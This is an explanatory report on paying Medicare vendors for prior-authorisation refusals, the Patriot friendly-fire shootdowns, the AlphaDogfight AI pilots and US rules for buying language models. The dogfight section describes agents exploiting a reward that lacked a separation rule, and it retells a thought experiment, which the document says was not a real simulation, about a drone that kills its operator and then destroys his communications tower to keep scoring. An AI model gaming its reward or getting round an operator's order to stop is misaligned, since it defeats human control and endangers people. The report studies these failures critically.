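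CMS also has evidence that prior authorisation can be safe. In the Federal Register (2025) notice announcing the trial, it cites an earlier scheme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys, which led to no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is reassuring about advance review in general, but much less so about paying the reviewer for refusals, because the ambulance requests are handled by Medicare's regular contractors, which are paid for their costs.

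Because the formula's penalty is so weak, protection against wrong refusals depends mostly on CMS's audits and its willingness to remove a vendor. Removal could be a strong deterrent, since a vendor would lose all its future income from the trial. But it works only if the audits find wrong refusals and CMS acts on them. In June 2026, members of Congress were still asking when CMS would share the findings of its first audit.

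### Refusals and delays in the first year

CMS has not published refusal and reversal rates for the whole trial. In a June 2026 letter, 31 House Democrats asked for these rates and for data on appeals and waiting times (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data, according to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Payer Issues). Most of what is known about refusals comes from the vendors and from about 1,000 pages of CMS records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit.

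Those records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer reported in August that it was approving about 80% of cases in Ohio. It had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22% of them for reasons such as an ineligible provider and was waiting for records on about 15%. If the 80% refers to the remaining cases, Innovaccer had refused roughly 5,700.

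Medicare Advantage insurers refuse about 12% of requests, but that figure covers all kinds of care, whereas CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste in them. A higher refusal rate in WISeR therefore doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. The difference between Virtix and Innovaccer is harder to explain, because both applied Medicare's rules under the same payment formula. The mix of services, local coverage rules and the quality of doctors' paperwork could all contribute. An audit of similar requests in both states would show how much of the difference came from the vendors.

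The evidence of delay is stronger. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two for urgent cases. One internal report described a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, an article in Newsweek, describes the warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
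- Zyter had sent no decision letters at all, as CMS learned in late February.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical reviews. The letters show CMS supervising its vendors, but they are more about lateness and paperwork than about whether the refusals were right.

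In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The sample is small and the association's members dislike the trial, but CMS's own letters support the general picture. Ohio doctors wrote to CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients also described the trial as "horrendous".

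### Effects on care and spending

KFF had expected the trial's first-year effect to be modest. The services in the trial accounted for $12.3 billion of traditional Medicare's spending in 2024, or 5.3% of spending under the part that pays for outpatient and doctors' services. But 83% of the $12.3 billion went on skin substitutes, and CMS expected its separate price cut to reduce national spending on them by nearly 90%. Prior authorisation can reduce the number of treatments but does not directly affect their price.

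The trial reduced patients' use of the services by more than "modest" might suggest. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, for the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the university's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the trial probably caused the drop.

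The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction in the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. If vendors had been stopping only injections that broke the coverage rules, the effect would probably have been steadier, unless doctors quickly learned which patients qualified. The researchers suggest that clinicians and vendors may have been getting used to the process, so part of the early drop may have come from delays.

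The study could not determine whether the care that patients went without was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula doesn't distinguish between the two either, since it counts a refusal as a saving unless somebody overturns it. The drop also includes care that doctors were deterred from requesting, for which vendors earn nothing. A vendor that taught doctors the coverage rules so well that they stopped making bad requests would do what CMS wants but lose its income.

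CMS requires vendors to educate doctors, and it plans to exempt doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved. An exemption spares these doctors the paperwork, but the vendor stops earning fees from their requests. If a doctor made 100 stimulator requests a year and the vendor refused ten, exempting her would cost the vendor up to $38,700 in fees. The vendor would also save the cost of 100 reviews, but this would make up for losing the full $38,700 only if each review cost at least $387. CMS has barred vendors from setting the approval requirement above 90%, so they cannot protect their fees by making exemptions harder to get.

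### The votes in Congress

In May 2026 GAO decided that CMS's notice announcing the trial was a rule, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO replied that although the coverage rules had stayed the same, the new reviews could change which claims Medicare paid, and so substantially affected patients and doctors.

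The decision let opponents force a vote on repeal. On July 16 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat. The vote followed party lines (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opposition in the House was less partisan. In September 2025 and again in June 2026, its Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but neither ban became law.

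The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. CMS has said it may add services, regions and companies. A June 2025 planning document, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Under the current formula, vendors would be paid more for refusing more expensive treatments.

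## Two defence systems: Patriot's classification rules and an AI pilot's reward

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people aboard. In 2020 an AI pilot beat a human pilot in a simulator by flying straight at him, which US pilots may not do in training. Engineers had coded Patriot's objective as rules for recognising a missile and the AI pilot's as a score for successful flying. The Army had bought Patriot and used it in combat, while the AI pilots came out of research agreements and the Air Force had not bought them for service.

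### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

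An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army accepted the automatic mode because it was available and might help in a Cold War emergency, but at first told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army thus got part of its specification from reused code, much as a police force gets a policy when it accepts a supplier's default threshold.

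Patriot's software contained no learned model and classified each object on the radar using hand-written criteria. These covered how the object was flying and whether it answered a coded radio query. Military aircraft carry a transponder, called "identification friend or foe", that replies to these queries. An aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, and neither does a missile. Michigan's fraud software similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as deliberate deception.

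In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried its transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

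The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that Patriot's classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

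But the criteria were only one of several causes:

| Cause | What the board found | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Much broader than the threat from Iraq required | The Tornado's descent matched them |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | They allowed the crew to fire in self-defence |
| Tornado's transponder | A fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show | An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack |
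| Battery's identification codes | The codes for a second, unencrypted query were missing | This made the accident more likely |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | With a delay, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US | A fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft |
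| Routes and instructions | Planners had not allowed for the battery's position, and guidance on flying without a transponder was misleading | The Tornado might otherwise have taken another route |

The missing codes may have mattered less than the board implied, because a transponder without power could not have answered either query. The other causes are harder to rank, since tighter criteria, a working transponder or a short delay might each have saved the crew.

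The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the transponder's failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and named both the transponder and the wide criteria (Hansard, 2004). The accounts are compatible but point to different remedies. The British had to repair their aircraft if the transponder was the problem, but if the criteria were also at fault, any friendly aircraft with a broken transponder was in danger until the Army changed the software or the firing rules.

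### Missed missiles and friendly losses

Broad criteria protect the battery against unexpected missiles. If a real anti-radiation missile gets through, it can destroy the radar used to defend troops against ballistic missiles, so many more people than the crew may die. How much harm broad criteria do depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each hostile missile.

In an invented example, a rule recognises every anti-radiation missile but also misclassifies one in 10,000 friendly flights as such a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so the rule would give about four false alarms.

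| | Anti-radiation missiles fired | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Light attack | 1 | 4 | 20% |

If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as missing a missile, then under the threshold formula from the benefits example, a crew should fire when an alarm is more than 50% likely to be real. The crew should therefore fire on an alarm in the heavy attack but not in the light one, even though the software is identical. In the light attack, firing at every alarm makes sense only if missing a missile is more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria that produced a tenth as many false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 71%, as long as the system still recognised the one missile.

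The real error rate for the war also depends heavily on the denominator. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth, and the Defense Science Board called this a substantial success. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. But by Hawley's count, those two were among 11 engagements, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are rare, even a very low false positive rate can make a large share of engagements wrong.

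The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises. Better transponders would reduce false alarms without letting more missiles through, so the two goals conflicted little in that part of the problem.

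### The workaround and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. By Hawley's account, on April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker switched on, searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

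Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account on some points. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. The summary does not explain how the equipment or the operators made this mistake. Hawley explains more, but he wrote more than a decade later. If he is right, the specification failed in a different way here. Commanders had added a human check without changing the software, and an order that sounded like an instruction to prepare had become permission to fire. The problem was not that the classification criteria were too broad for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

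After the second loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often land before a unit could get permission to fire, so in Hawley's view the restriction took Patriot "out of the fight". No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

Later changes were less drastic. The Army added more oversight of launch decisions and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. British commanders recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, and for software and displays that gave operators more control. None of the recommendations listed in the British summary deals with the classification criteria, which were in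 American software. British liaison officers were to follow up on what the US did.

### Trust in the software

A human made the decision to fire on the Tornado, so Hawley is mainly interested in why the human check failed. He had warned the Army in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. He says the Army instead became complacent after the 1991 war, put less experienced crews in charge and cut their training. Crews practised "rote drills" and learned to trust the system without question. A general later asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

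US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Hawley has an interest in showing that his own warnings were right, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley doesn't want to abolish automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

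Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most testing until the design is nearly finished, when there is little time or money to change it. Yet engineers often learn how people will use an automated system only by watching them use a prototype. The Pentagon's newer software-buying rules are partly meant to allow this kind of learning.

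### A contest for AI pilots

The AlphaDogfight Trials let officials watch prototypes before anyone bought a finished aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, wanted to know whether AI could learn close-range air combat. A research consortium issued the solicitation in the summer of 2019, and DARPA (2019) announced eight teams, ranging from small companies to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest. There was no prize money, according to the organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022).

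In the August 2020 final, a small company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who never fired a shot. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at once, fired head-on, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

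Human pilots in training may not do this. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in most air-to-air training, and 1,000 feet apart at night. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots also may not normally face each other directly. The rules prevent collisions, but they also serve a purpose in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

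### What the reward contained

Engineers trained the agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring a higher total. The reward is therefore the software's objective function. The reward set out here is the one used by Lockheed Martin's team, not Heron's. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives that reward and describes how the contest awarded points.

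An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it pointed its nose at it, within a narrow cone, from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

so a closer shot did more harm, up to the 500-foot limit. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a near miss or for flying through debris.

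A beginner would almost never hit anything, and so would learn little from this score alone. The Lockheed team therefore used *reward shaping*, which means adding smaller rewards for behaviour that experts think is useful. It trained three agents with different rewards, and a fourth that chose which of them should fly the aircraft from moment to moment. Two of the three were "shooters", whose reward came to this:

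reward = −(θ / 180)^(4/9) + own aim − opponent's aim − low flying

Here θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. For the more conservative shooter, "own aim" was worth about 3 when the agent had its opponent in its sights at a suitable range, and "opponent's aim" cost about 3 when the positions were reversed. "Low flying" cost up to 4 below about 1,300 feet. The simulator recalculated all this 50 times a second. (Two of the printed formulas have signs that contradict the descriptions beside them. Taken literally, one would reward the agent for being in its opponent's sights. These are probably misprints, so the figures here follow the descriptions.)

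The third agent learned to get into the "control zone" behind an opponent, where fighter pilots traditionally want to be. Its reward also counted position, from +1 directly behind the opponent to −1 in front. For two aircraft 1,500 feet apart, with the agent aiming accurately, the published values give roughly:

| Situation | Conservative shooter | Control-zone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, at the same speed | +3 | +4 |
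| Head-on, with the opponent not yet aiming | +3 | +2 |
| Head-on, with both aiming | 0 | −1 |

The shooter gained as much reward from a head-on shot as from one behind, provided it aimed first. Pope and colleagues also say that the shooters learned to attack from every side because their reward did not depend on which side they were on. The control-zone agent was penalised for getting too close, but only behind the opponent, and the penalty was meant to stop it overshooting. None of the three agents lost reward simply for passing within 100 feet of an oncoming aircraft.

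At first, the agent that chose between them was penalised for being anywhere but behind the opponent. The team removed this penalty in the seventh version. In tests of 300 fights, wins minus losses rose from 95 for the sixth version to 111 for the seventh. The seventh version also had an extra shooter to choose from, so the change in reward may not explain the gain. But the team was choosing agents by their results in fights, which gave it no reason to keep a rule about position.

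The contest did include an altitude limit. The version that Lockheed entered in the final lost 57 of its 300 test fights, but none by flying too low. The agents could learn a safety rule when they were penalised for breaking it.

The missing rule doesn't fully explain the head-on attacks. The agents also knew exactly where both aircraft were, which never happens in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). With perfect information and very accurate aim, an agent could expect to win a pass that would be risky for a human. Noisy sensors might have made the tactic less attractive even with the same reward.

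Whether leaving out the rule was a mistake is also debatable. The contest was meant to test whether AI could learn to dogfight, and a collision in a simulator hurts nobody. In war, a commander might accept a high risk to an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a crewed one. But somebody should decide deliberately whether to accept that risk, since the answer depends on what the aircraft costs and who else is flying nearby. In the contest, a win that narrowly avoided a collision earned the same score as a safe one.

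### Adding the rules for live flight

One remedy is to add a penalty, but DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour nobody intended, so each new term needs its own tests. The size of the penalty also matters. In the simulation study *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty for leaving the permitted area was so large that an agent that killed two opponents and then crossed the boundary would still end with a negative reward.

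That penalty is heavy, but enough kills can outweigh it. Suppose a kill earns 1 point and a breach loses 2.5 points. An agent that can kill three opponents by crossing the boundary, and none by staying inside, scores 0.5 if it crosses and 0 if it stays. If policy forbids the breach whatever the gain, engineers need something outside the reward, such as separate software that overrides the agent's commands or a pilot who can take over.

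DARPA's next phase moved towards real aircraft, while Johns Hopkins APL continued to work on the simulations. In 2021 DARPA added missiles and a second friendly aircraft, partly to see whether agents would respect restrictions on firing when a friendly aircraft was in the way. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) announced the first flights in which AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, at close range against an F-16 flown by a human.

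These flights took place over California in 2023. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and later tried nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. That is four times the usual training minimum and about 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes. Johns Hopkins APL says engineers ran another set of tests before the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the aircraft in May 2024.

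The safety of the flights is good evidence that the combination of software, gradual testing and human backup worked, but weaker evidence that the agents had learned the rules, because a pilot was there to stop a violation. An uncrewed aircraft would need another form of backup.

Like the trials, the X-62A flights were research. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists government laboratories, universities and companies as partners and describes the Air Force's spending as an investment in experiments.

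### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the US Air Force's AI testing, told a conference in London a story about an AI drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, the drone's operator told it not to attack, and it killed him because he was keeping it from earning points. When engineers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it. Many news outlets reported that this had happened in an Air Force simulation, but it had not. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

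The story's logic resembles that of a reward with a missing rule, though it is not evidence about any real drone. The imaginary engineers rewarded the drone for destroying targets but not for obeying an order to stop. They then penalised one way of avoiding the order but not another. AlphaDogfight is better evidence that rewards can go wrong in this way, because the agents, the reward and the fights were real.

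### Finding the fault before a contract

Patriot's criteria were written for the wrong setting, and the dogfight reward omitted a rule, so the two faults need different checks. An inspector who read Patriot's criteria in its code could still have found them reasonable, because they did describe anti-radiation missiles. To see the problem, she would have needed to compare them with what Iraq could fire and how many friendly aircraft would be overhead. Someone would have to repeat that comparison for each war, long after the purchase.

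An inspector could have compared the AI pilot's reward with the Air Force's training rules and noticed that nothing in the reward discouraged close head-on passes. She could not have found the resulting tactic by reading the trained model, so she would also have had to watch it fly. Engineers can fix a fault in a hand-written rule by editing it directly, but they may have to retrain a learned agent and then check that retraining has not introduced another fault. The Lockheed team needed up to a month to train each of its three basic agents.

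The US Air Force is developing uncrewed fighters to accompany piloted ones, and it wants to be able to buy the aircraft and the software that flies them from different companies. This makes bad software easier to replace, but somebody has to ensure that no rule is left out because each supplier expects the other to handle it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that weapons which fail in unfamiliar conditions have design problems that operators can't be expected to fix. It wants certification to reveal the design choices before the government awards a contract, with evidence of where the system can be trusted and where it is likely to fail.

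Certification of this kind would probably have caught the missing separation rule. It would have helped less with Patriot unless the certificate had listed the conditions it covered and expired when the Army sent the system somewhere different. Hawley's experience suggests that a review of documents before award would also miss problems that appear only when crews use the equipment. A contest between working prototypes can reveal some of these problems earlier. DARPA discovered the head-on attacks in a simulator, before it put the agents in an aircraft or anyone ordered a fleet.

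## Language models in US government contracts: neutrality and permitted uses

A federal agency that buys access to a large language model cannot alter the model itself, the way engineers could rewrite Patriot's classification rules or change the AI pilots' reward. The developer trains the model to predict text, then to give the kinds of answers the developer wants, and sells much the same model to all its customers. The agency can add its own instructions and filters, but otherwise it has to specify in a contract how the model should behave and what agency staff may use it for.

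Specifying a general-purpose model is harder than specifying a system with one job. A ShotSpotter alert is correct only if there was a gunshot. But staff may use a general-purpose model to draft letters, summarise security incidents and answer questions about history, and no single error rate covers all these tasks. The agency may also buy the model from a reseller or software company that had no part in training it.

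Since July 2025 the US government has tried to specify that most of the language models it buys must be politically neutral. In 2026 the Pentagon also tried to remove a vendor's limits on military use of its model, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

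The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to admit uncertainty where good information is missing or conflicts. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma. Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

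The neutrality principle tests both what the model writes and what the developer intended. A buyer can observe the model's output but usually can't observe the developer's intent. The intent test has an exception for openness, which a developer can use by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions it gives the model.

Trump justified the order by saying that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that built-in ideology makes it less accurate. He accepted that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but argued that it has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice truth to an agenda. The order gives three examples of bias, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made similar images for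 other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

These faults need different tests. An evaluator can check the depiction of the Founding Fathers against the historical record, and can catch the unequal refusals by swapping one race for another in the request. The apocalypse answer is a moral judgement, so an evaluator needs a view about values to mark it wrong, even though most people would reject it.

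### What vendors have to disclose

The White House budget office turned the principles into instructions for buyers on December 11, 2025, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum, which supplements general guidance on buying AI from that April, leaves out "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle. It relies mainly on paperwork. Every solicitation for a language model must ask the vendor for:

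- its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and of its known risks;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for instance when the public will use the model. It might request the model's standing instructions, a list of what the filters block, details of any training done abroad, or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB advises against demanding the "model weights", the numbers inside a model that are set during training. These are unrelated to the policy weights in the Boston bus example.

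Agencies should also make these requirements "material" to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

OMB did not set a passing score, say which questions to ask, or define how different two answers must be to count as bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable. New York's contract for gunshot detection had a flawed formula, but auditors could show what was wrong with it because it was in writing. Even when a vendor provides the documents OMB requires, the agency still has to decide what would count as failure.

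The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, wrote a standard clause for AI contracts and changed it substantially between drafts. The March version is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares it with the June version. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

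| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Ideology | Ban on favouring dogmas, with DEI as the example | Ban on favouring any "ideological dogma" | Ban mostly gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
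| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's bill for removal after a breach | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer chooses | Capped at 25% of the order |

On a $2 million order, the final cap would be $500,000. The vendor must also tell the government within seven days about any change that makes the model materially more biased, less truthful or less safe. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers government contracts for a language model or a product that depends on one. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

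Between June and October, the vendor's duty became easier to meet, but the government's power to suspend became broader. A company could make every reasonable effort and still lose the work because its model did badly on a test the company had never seen. In the first two drafts, GSA reserved the right to keep its test questions secret, though the June version would have required it to reveal them if it used the results against a vendor. GSA has a good reason for secrecy, since a vendor that knew the questions could train its model to answer just those, but it could still publish its scoring rules and some sample questions.

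On October 20, a day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials three templates for applying the two principles. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), one helps an office choose which documents to request, and the other two supply wording for the solicitation and the contract. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. GSA, by contrast, had by then removed most references to the principles, so the same vendor could face quite different language from two federal buyers.

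### Objections from vendors and researchers

Many vendors objected that they can't control the models they sell. Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, told GSA that holding it to the rule for those models rested on a "fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". A contractors' coalition argued that such companies can't guarantee neutrality. Will (2026) reports these comments in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The objection is strong against June's unqualified duty to "ensure" neutrality but weaker against the final wording, because a reseller can at least test several models and decline to offer the worst.

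Lawyers and researchers worried more about how the clause's wording would be interpreted. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that the phrase might become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but said officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the changes suggested that the original requirement was unworkable. All three spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

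*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that under the March draft a federal reviewer might treat testing for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly expect companies to do it. Amsterdam's developers, for example, compared their model's mistakes by nationality and then reweighted the training data. Reviewers could disagree about whether this corrected an error or manipulated results to favour a group.

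### Where accuracy and neutrality might conflict

Suppose an analyst at the US health department asks a model why the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated Black patients' needs. An accurate answer is that the algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and less money was spent on Black patients. The two principles don't conflict here. Leaving race out of the answer would violate both, since the order condemns the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex".

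She then asks whether this was an example of systemic racism. Some people use that term for any institution whose ordinary rules leave one race worse off, regardless of intent, and by that definition the answer is yes. Others think racism requires prejudice, and the cost figures don't show any. The order lists systemic racism among the concepts that count as DEI when a model incorporates them. A model that answered "yes" without qualification might therefore fail the neutrality test, but answering "no" would mean adopting the definition that requires prejudice.

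The best answer would probably give the facts, explain both definitions and say that the conclusion depends on which one the analyst uses, but it might still fail the test. A reviewer who regards the concept as a dogma could object to the model treating it as a reasonable option. A reviewer who thinks researchers have settled the matter could call the answer falsely balanced, since the truth-seeking principle requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty only where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The developer could also point out that the analyst asked for the judgement, which the order allows. The definitions don't determine which of these people is right, so the result depends on who grades the answer.

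Paired prompts, one of the methods OMB mentions, have a related weakness. One prompt might ask whether a claim popular with Republicans is true, and its partner might ask about a similar claim popular with Democrats. In a hypothetical set of 20 pairs, the evidence might support the same answer to both prompts in 12 pairs and only one of the two claims in the other eight.

| | Pairs answered alike | Pairs answered accurately |
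|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the evidence | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model that always treats both claims alike | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

A buyer that scored only how alike the answers were would choose the less accurate model. One solution is to use pairs only to test things that should be the same on both sides, such as the model's willingness to help, the length of its answer, and how much evidence it requires before accepting a claim. A model that writes a campaign speech for one party but refuses to write one for the other is not neutral, whatever the facts about their policies. The evaluator can then score factual questions separately, against evidence. Where facts can't settle a question, such as what systemic racism means, someone has to define a good answer in the marking scheme before the test.

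### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concerned how the military may use a model rather than what the model writes, which is the subject of the neutrality rules. The Pentagon (the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls it) began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

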